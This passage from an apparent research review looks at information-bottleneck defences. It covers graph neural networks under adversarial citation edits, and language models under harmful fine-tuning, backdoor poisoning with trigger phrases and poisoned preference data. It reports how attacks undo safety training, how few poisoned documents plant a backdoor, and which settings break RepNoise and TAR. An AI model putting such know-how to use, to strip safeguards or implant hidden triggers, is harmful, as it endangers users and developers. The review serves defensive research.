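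The ablation doesn't show that the penalty makes the model ignore those edges. The penalty on the choice of neighbours is zero when every neighbour is equally likely, so it discourages selectiveness. If a paper has one real and one false citation, always ignoring the false one incurs a penalty of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. At a weight of 0.01 or less, this is too small to matter much. Perhaps the learned scores and the random sampling make the model ignore the false edges. Or perhaps the penalty helps by preventing one false neighbour from getting nearly all the weight. Training the same sampling network with both penalty weights at zero would separate these explanations.

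Another experiment suggests that the method also helps when there are no false edges to ignore. After training, Wu, Ren and colleagues added random noise to every paper's features and left the citations unchanged. On Cora, at the middle noise level, GAT scored 41.7%, the version that compresses only the choice of neighbours 49.6% and the full model 49.1%. On Pubmed, however, compressing only the choice of neighbours barely helped (50.9% against GAT's 50.2%), while the full model reached 57.2%.

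### A less favourable retest

Dai, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework of Graph Information Bottleneck for Robustness and Membership Privacy*, retested GIB while developing a variant called RM-GIB. They used fewer labels for Cora and Citeseer (2% of the papers) and attacked a random 15% of the nodes. The table gives accuracy on each graph before and after Nettack's changes:

| Dataset | Graph | GCN | GIB | GCNJaccard | RM-GIB |
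|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Clean | 73.2% | 72.5% | 68.9% | 78.5% |
| | Nettack | 54.6% | 60.1% | 58.6% | 65.6% |
| Citeseer | Clean | 72.1% | 71.0% | 72.2% | 73.9% |
| | Nettack | 62.3% | 63.8% | 68.9% | 69.9% |
| Pubmed | Clean | 79.8% | 78.1% | 79.5% | 81.4% |
| | Nettack | 68.2% | 67.5% | 74.0% | 75.0% |

GIB still helps on Cora. On Pubmed, where it previously had a large lead over GCNJaccard, it now trails by 6.5 points and does slightly worse than an undefended GCN. Under Metattack, an availability poison, GIB scores 61.5% on Pubmed and GCN 67.5%. The different targets and labels may explain some of the change. Dai and colleagues wanted to show that RM-GIB was better, so they had little reason to get the most out of GIB, though they did tune every competitor on validation data.

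They also added the ordinary VIB objective to a GCN, without compressing the choice of neighbours. Under Nettack, this gained 3.4 points on Cora and 0.8 on Citeseer. The Cora gain is close to the 3.6 points from feature compression in the earlier ablation, so two groups with different set-ups found that compressing representations alone gives little protection here.

RM-GIB compresses each paper's words with a VIB-style encoder and learns a probability of keeping each neighbour. An additional training signal comes from a small network that estimates how related the words of two linked papers are. The model learns to drop links with low scores as noise. Removing this signal lowered accuracy, especially on the attacked graph. RM-GIB thus relies on much the same assumption as GCNJaccard, that a citation between dissimilar papers is probably false.

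Under Nettack, RM-GIB is more accurate than GCNJaccard, a simple filter, by 7.0 points on Cora and 1.0 on each of the other two datasets. Its lead is larger on the clean graphs (9.6, 1.7 and 1.9 points), so it loses slightly more accuracy to the attack than GCNJaccard does. Some of RM-GIB's accuracy comes from a step unrelated to compression, in which the model labels the unlabelled papers itself and trains again on those labels.

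Dai and colleagues' privacy test gives indirect evidence about memorisation. A membership inference attack uses a model's outputs to infer whether a given example was in its training set, which is easier when the model has overfitted. On Cora, the attack scored 90.6% against GCN, where guessing would score 50%. GIB lowered the score only to 86.6%, whereas retraining a GCN on its own predicted labels, without any bottleneck, lowered it to 61.6%. This fits the theory that limiting I(X;Z) leaves much of the information about the training set in the weights.

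*SA2GFM* (2025) uses an IB objective when pre-training a graph foundation model, which learns general patterns from graphs in advance and then adapts to a new one with few labels. Under the heaviest targeted poisoning tested on Wiki-CS, the model scored 50.7% and the strongest competitor 46.4%. The paper attributes its results to both the bottleneck and a special fine-tuning step, so this comparison can't show how much the bottleneck contributes.

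### Attackers who know the defence

Wu, Ren and colleagues ran Nettack with default settings, so it chose its changes using a simplified, undefended network. The attack therefore didn't account for the real model sampling neighbours. Dai and colleagues also used standard attacks.

Defences often look much weaker against an informed attacker. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, designed attacks against seven popular graph defences, including GCNJaccard and RGCN, the two that GIB had beaten. Measured robustness fell by 40% on average, and almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN. The researchers developed a first working attack on GCNJaccard in about half an hour. They listed GIB in their survey of 49 methods but didn't test it because its developers hadn't designed it as a defence.

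Their scoring also included a baseline missing from the GIB experiments, a network that ignores citations. It is less accurate on clean graphs, but changes to the citations can't harm it. If a defended model scores lower than this network, discarding the graph is the better defence. Accuracy of around 30% on Cora after four changes may be lower than this network's.

The choice of targets affects the results even without an informed attacker. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) criticises the usual mix of ten confident, ten borderline and twenty random targets, which was used for GIB. This mix can leave out well-connected nodes, which are harder to attack. With more varied targets, one Nettack change before training made GCN misclassify 33.5% of the targets on Cora, while GNNGuard, which filters edges between dissimilar nodes, misclassified 7.5%.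 However, Ngo and colleagues didn't design attacks to defeat each defence, and GNNGuard is one of the seven defences that Mujkanovic and colleagues weakened.

Some newer work tests defences against informed attackers. *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026), for example, tests a method for cleaning graphs against an attacker who knows every detail of the defender's model. No attack adapted to GIB or RM-GIB appears to have been published as of October 2026. An easy first step would be to run both on the altered graphs that Mujkanovic and colleagues released. If accuracy collapsed on any of them, GIB would no longer appear robust. If it didn't, an attack designed for the sampling step would still be necessary, because SVD-GCN, one of the seven defences, partly passed a similar check and then failed badly against an attack designed for it.

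## Experiments: harmful and poisoned data in language models

*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence based on information-bottleneck theory. The defence resisted harmful fine-tuning in the paper's own tests but often failed when other researchers varied those tests slightly. A 2026 defence has done better so far, but its "bottleneck" does not involve mutual information. Backdooring a language model takes roughly the same number of poisoned examples however much clean data surrounds them, which is close to what the description-length theory predicts.

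### How harmful fine-tuning works

Fine-tuning on a modest number of harmful examples can undo a chat model's safety training. The available defences depend on who runs the fine-tuning. If the developer has released the weights, attackers can run the training themselves with any settings, so the defender can only prepare the model before releasing it. If the model is offered through a fine-tuning service, customers only upload data, so the provider can build a defence into the training.

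To measure how harmful a fine-tuned model has become, researchers ask it harmful questions that were not in its training data and run a classifier on the answers. Most of the experiments below use BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers covering 14 kinds of harm, including animal abuse and violent crime. Some researchers report the classifier's average score, from 0 to 1, and others report the percentage of answers it flags, so figures from different papers aren't directly comparable.

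The score measures a model's willingness to give harmful answers, not its competence. As a control, Rosati and colleagues trained a network with random initial weights on 10,000 harmful examples. It scored between 0.82 and 0.86, higher than a chat model given the same training (0.72 to 0.74). The network had learned to imitate the look of harmful text, so a high score doesn't prove that a model gives dangerous help.

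### From less information to harder relearning

Representation Noising (RepNoise) is for developers who release their models' weights. The attacker trains without a bottleneck, so any compression has to happen before release. Evidence suggests that safety training leaves a model's harmful abilities in place and only teaches the model to bypass them, which would explain why they come back so quickly. Rosati and colleagues therefore want to remove the information that makes relearning easy.

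1. **Fine-tuning is a journey.** The attacker starts from the released weights θ₀ and wants to reach weights θ* that do well on harmful data. A formula adapted from Achille, Mbeng and Soatto (2019) gives the probability of getting there within a certain number of training steps.
2. **The hardest starting point has the least information.** A theorem states that the θ₀ with the lowest probability of reaching θ* is the one that minimises I(X;Z), where X is the harmful text and Z the model's internal representation of it.
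3. **No information, no answer.** The model's output depends on the prompt only through Z, so it can't hold more information about the prompt than Z does. If Z contains nothing about a harmful prompt, the model can't give a relevant answer to it.

The defender then trains the model to minimise

$$\ell_{\text{stability}} + \beta\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - c\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

The stability term is the ordinary loss on harmless text, which keeps the model useful. The ascent term is the ordinary loss on harmful text, and the minus sign makes the model worse at producing it. The noise term pushes the representations of harmful text towards Gaussian noise, layer by layer. (The paper calls the weights α and β, in that order. Here β is the weight on compression, as elsewhere.)

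Ordinary IB training compresses every input while keeping the information that predicts its label. RepNoise compresses only the texts that the defender has marked as harmful, ideally until no information about them remains, so the defender has to know in advance roughly what the attacker will train on.

The third step is true but has little bearing on relearning, because it applies to the weights as released and fine-tuning changes the layers that compute Z. The prompt still contains the same information, so a retrained network can extract it again. A network with a one-bit representation was able to memorise every wrong label for the same reason.

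That leaves the theorem to carry the argument, and the formula behind it is, by the paper's own description, a simplified approximation:

$$p \approx e^{-[L(\theta^*)-L(\theta_0)]}\int e^{-\int_0^{t^*}\nabla L(\theta_t)\,dt}\,d\theta$$

L is the loss on harmful data. Rosati and colleagues say that gradient ascent, which raises L(θ₀), helps the defender through both factors. Read literally, the first factor works against the defender, since it grows with L(θ₀) because a larger drop in loss makes the descent easier. The case for the ascent term therefore has to rest on the integral.

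In theory, the noise term is the KL penalty from VIB, which is infinite for a language model because its activations contain no noise. The implementation instead uses the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how different two collections of samples look. If a collection pools many texts, the harmful representations can look like noise as a group while each text still has its own distinct point, so no information need be lost.

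### What the first tests showed

The main test was an attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples at three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. The table gives average harmfulness scores at the lowest and highest rates.

| Defence before release | Before attack | Low rate, 1,000 | Low rate, 10,000 | High rate, 1,000 | High rate, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
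| None | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| More safety training | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gradient ascent only | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Ascent and stability terms | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise (all three terms) | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

The last two rows differ only in the noise term, so they test a compression term much more cleanly than the backdoor experiments on images did. The term clearly matters within these attacks, though not necessarily because it removes information.

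The defence changed scores on seven standard benchmarks by at most two points, and the defended model learned five harmless data-to-text tasks as well as the original did. When Rosati and colleagues left a category of harm out of the defence and then attacked the model with examples from it, the harmfulness score stayed at or below 0.14.

They also tested which layers the defence depends on. Freezing the first ten or so layers during defensive training removed the protection (0.72 to 0.73 after an attack), while freezing the upper layers, 20 to 31, made almost no difference. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, was worse at telling harmful texts from safe ones in the defended model than in the original. A harmful fine-tuning attack on the original model didn't improve the probe, which suggests that the attack mostly reactivates something the model already has.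 However, the probe only measures how easily a text's harmfulness can be read from the activations, which is a tiny part of I(X;Z).

The paper reports that higher learning rates and more data can defeat the defence, which is also sensitive to its own settings. It needs paired safe and unsafe examples, which are expensive to collect. Defending against harmful question-answering didn't protect against training for toxic text, and even switching to another set of harmful questions could break the defence. Harmless fine-tuning on one of the five tasks also seemed to weaken it, since a later attack reached 0.27, compared with 0.08 without the harmless fine-tuning.

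### The independent evaluation

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested the RepNoise model released by its developers, mostly with the kind of attack it was meant to withstand. The original test code always presented the harmful examples in the same order, so repeating an attack always gave the same result. Using that order, Qi and colleagues reproduced the published scores. They then shuffled the data and ran each attack five times. At the stronger settings, the worst of the five runs left the defended model about as harmful as an undefended one.

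The attacks broke the defence more consistently when a widely used training library replaced the original code, with the set-up otherwise nearly the same. An attacker needs only one successful run, so neither the average over runs nor a single run in which the defence held is the right measure of this kind of defence.

The result most relevant to the IB argument is that fine-tuning a RepNoise-trained model on a small set of entirely harmless examples brought back much of the harmful behaviour. This conflicts with the evaluation by Rosati and colleagues, who had reported that RepNoise could mitigate attacks of this type. Qi and colleagues reason that if a model has really lost some information, training on data without that information can't restore it. By that test, RepNoise had hidden the harmful ability without removing it from the weights. This would be expected if pushing activations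 towards noise leaves most of the knowledge in the weights intact.

They found the same thing in a second defence, Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), which begins with a similar step and then trains the model to withstand simulated attacks. Part of its protection seemed to come from unstable training, because the first steps of an attack produced very large gradients that wrecked the model. Attacks that avoided this instability recovered most of the knowledge.

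Qi and colleagues checked their re-implementation with the developers of both defences. They accept that such defences may still make attacks harder, and RepNoise's developers had already warned about high learning rates. But they argue that neither defence can yet withstand an attacker who adapts, and that the evaluations made it look as if both could.

### A bottleneck that doesn't limit information

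*Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) addresses the easier problem, in which the provider runs the fine-tuning and the attacker only supplies data. The researchers first tried to find out why earlier defences fail. In one stress test, they trained a model on harmful examples while penalising any movement away from the original weights. Between steps 60 and 600, the distance from those weights hardly changed, going from 0.90 to 0.88, but the share of harmful answers rose from 8% to 73%. Holding the internal representations near their original values worked no better. Their drift stayed at about 35 while the share of harmful answers rose from 12% to 59%.

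Their explanation is that a large network has so many adjustable weights that training can nearly always find a way round a constraint on some of them. They therefore looked for a place that every answer must pass through. A language model scores each possible next word t by multiplying its final hidden state h, a long list of numbers, by a vector for that word:

$$\text{score}(t) = h^{\top} w_t$$

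The word vectors stay fixed, so a model can only start a harmful answer if h moves towards the vectors of the words that begin one. Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR) prevents this for up to eight "anchor" questions that the safe model refuses. The provider records h for each anchor question before fine-tuning, then adds a penalty during fine-tuning equal to 50 times the mean squared distance between the current h and the recorded one.

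In SBR, "bottleneck" refers to geometry. The method doesn't limit how many bits h can hold about the prompt, and the argument for it doesn't use mutual information. Unlike RepNoise, which tries to erase the model's representation of harmful requests, SBR preserves that representation because the model needs it to recognise requests it should refuse.

In the main experiments, 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful and the rest came from an ordinary task such as classifying film reviews or solving school mathematics problems. Training ran for 20 passes through about 1,000 examples. The table gives averages over four tasks for Llama-3.1-8B. The last column comes from a separate backdoor test, in which harmful requests got an answer only if they ended with a trigger word.

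| Defence | What it constrains | Harmful answers | Task performance | Harmful answers when triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 70.7% | 78.1% | 65.7% |
| Vaccine | Drift of internal representations | 62.5% | 73.3% | 67.2% |
| Booster | Harmful gradient directions | 62.3% | 73.7% | 63.2% |
| Lisa | Distance from the original weights | 52.5% | 73.5% | 31.4% |
| DeepAlign | Probabilities of the first few output words | 25.1% | 76.0% | 16.9% |
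| SBR | Final hidden state on anchor questions | 5.7% | 78.2% | 4.7% |

Without the trigger, the undefended model in the backdoor test gave harmful answers only 3.2% of the time, so it would have passed a routine safety check. About 50 of its roughly 1,000 training examples contained the trigger.

Lu and colleagues then extended training to 50 passes. They report that existing defences let the harmful share climb above 30% within ten passes, some of them by the fifth, while SBR remained effective throughout. This fits Vaccine, Booster and Lisa better than DeepAlign, which was still at 25.9% after 20 passes on the film reviews. A defence that survives only a short run is of little use to customers, who often need long training to reach good accuracy on their own task.

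The penalty worked best on the last layer, layer 32, where it left 5.8% harmful answers, compared with 55.9% on layer 30 and 76.8% on layer 2. When the penalty is on an earlier layer, the layers after it can rebuild what it removed.

Even a single anchor question cut the harmful share from 67.8% to about 6%. The proposed reason is that harmful requests all lie close together in the final layer, so keeping one of them in place also keeps its neighbours in place. The average distance from a question about making a bomb was 2.5 for 100 unseen harmful requests and 6.8 for 100 harmless inputs. But the harmless inputs were film reviews to classify, which differ from the anchor in format as well as in harmfulness. Harmless questions of the same kind, such as how to make bread, would have been a fairer comparison.

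Lu and colleagues say that SBR kept harmful answers below 10% on all three models they tested, even when 30% of the data was harmful. Their own figure for Gemma at that level is 10.3%, a trivial overshoot. The untested cases are more important:

- RepNoise was not among the baselines.
- The attacks did not adapt to the defence. The penalty acts on the state from which the model begins its answer, and the experiments don't show how well it covers answers that turn harmful later on.
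- An attacker who holds the weights can simply leave the penalty out.

The method also can't make an unsafe model safe, and it doesn't address prompts that trick a model without retraining. SBR appeared only in May 2026, and an evaluation like the one RepNoise went through would be more informative than any of these numbers.

### Low-rank fine-tuning

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a large model with less memory and compute than full fine-tuning. It keeps the original weight matrix W fixed and trains only a correction BAᵀ, where A and B are thin matrices with the same number of columns, called the rank. A small rank limits how much training can change the model, so LoRA is a crude counterpart to limiting the information in the weights. If this limit helped against harmful examples, it would be convenient, because many people already use LoRA.

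The available results are discouraging. Every run in the table above used LoRA with rank 16, and the undefended model still complied with 70.7% of harmful requests and 65.7% of triggered ones. Lu and colleagues also tried a far tighter restriction: rank 1, with A set to random numbers and frozen so that only B was trained. With each of eight random choices of A, the model gave harmful answers more than 65% of the time, although the eight weight changes were almost perpendicular to one another. Their proof shows that a random A almost surely leaves some room to reduce the harmful loss, but not how much, so the experiment is the better evidence.

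A rank of 1 still leaves thousands of adjustable numbers per layer. More importantly, the attack may need very little information, because the pre-trained model can already produce the harmful answers and fine-tuning only has to stop it from refusing. All the harmful examples share that one change in behaviour, whereas the weights have to store random labels one by one. A cap loose enough to let a customer train the model on a new task is probably loose enough for this attack too.

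These experiments don't show whether low rank slows the damage, because they include no matching full-rank runs. The TAR evaluation does include such a comparison, and its result is evidence against LoRA as a safeguard. With otherwise identical settings, low-rank fine-tuning largely broke TAR's protection, while fine-tuning all the weights had only partly broken it in the original tests.

### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

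The earlier calculation with image patches suggested that the number of poisoned examples matters much more than their share of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this at scale in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text, as developers do in practice. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens (word fragments). They also varied the amount of data and the random seed, and trained 72 models in total.

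They scored the attack by perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is. If perplexity rises by 50 after the trigger, the output is visibly broken. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at the end of training for every model size. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the attack worked as well on the largest model with less than a twentieth of the share.

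The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger phrase followed them. Raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. In a milder version, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to switch to German after the trigger, and 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for an 80% success rate at all three dataset sizes. Clean accuracy stayed high.

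They also searched for formulas that fit the results. For a dataset of n examples, k of them poisoned, the fit for Llama is

$$\text{attack success} = 0.86\; n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples out of 1,000 and about 34 out of 100,000. The formula is weak evidence for anything beyond that comparison. The researchers note that many other formulas would fit equally well, and their fit for GPT-3.5 Turbo gives 32 to 37 examples, whereas the experiments needed 50 to 90.

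### Does description length explain the constant?

Souly and colleagues' result fits an argument from description length, though they don't make that argument. A rule such as "after this phrase, write gibberish" has the same length however large the dataset is, as does the rule for the image patch.

In the harmful fine-tuning experiment, the researchers added, for every poisoned example, a harmful request that had no trigger and received a refusal. A model that already recognises harmful requests then only has to learn which half of them to answer. Without the trigger rule, listing that half takes about two bits per poisoned example, or 96 bits for 50 of them. This number is the same with 1,000 harmless examples as with 100,000, so the amount of clean data doesn't affect how many poisoned examples are needed before the rule takes fewer bits than the list.

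Description length doesn't predict the number itself, however. A short trigger phrase ought to be worth storing well before 100 long documents of gibberish, yet 100 were too few. The number also depended on things that have no place in the theory:

- With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attack needed 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate tested and 90 at the lowest.
- Packing more poisoned examples into each training batch raised the number needed. The researchers suspect that the model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data.
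- Clean training afterwards weakened the backdoor. An ideal learner would have no reason to forget the rule, because clean text without the trigger doesn't contradict it.

The theory explains why the number stays flat, and gradient descent determines how large it is. Manoj and Blum's theorem gives the same flat pattern for learners that fit every training example. Hanneke and colleagues' voting learner would avoid this pattern, but training a large language model many times on separate groups of data would be very expensive.

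These results don't show a working attack on a finished product. The pre-training backdoors produced gibberish or German, which are easy to measure and not very dangerous. In a follow-up test, the researchers used German as a stand-in for harmful output and gave the poisoned models corrective training, with German questions answered in English. About 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate below 30% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and almost to zero for Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers caution that Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found backdoors that survived safety training in larger models, though those backdoors were not planted during pre-training. The largest model the researchers trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters, and they leave open whether more complicated behaviour would take more poisoned data.

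### Poisoned preferences

Bad data can also enter training through human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model is trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work by Rando and Tramèr, who planted a backdoor by poisoning these comparisons.

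A VIB reward model is attractive because preferences are noisy and a reward model can rely on irrelevant features such as length. Each comparison is a two-class label, so the noise threshold from the theory applies directly. If a quarter of the comparisons are mislabelled at random, a VIB can learn at any β below (1 − 2 × 0.25)² = 0.25, and within that range it may well drop some irrelevant detail.

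An attacker could poison the comparisons by marking the harmful answer as the better one whenever the prompt contains a trigger. Following the trigger would then predict the labels better and take up no extra space in the representation, so the objective would reward it, as it does for images. Good results for a VIB reward model on clean or randomly noisy preferences would therefore not show that it resists this kind of poisoning.
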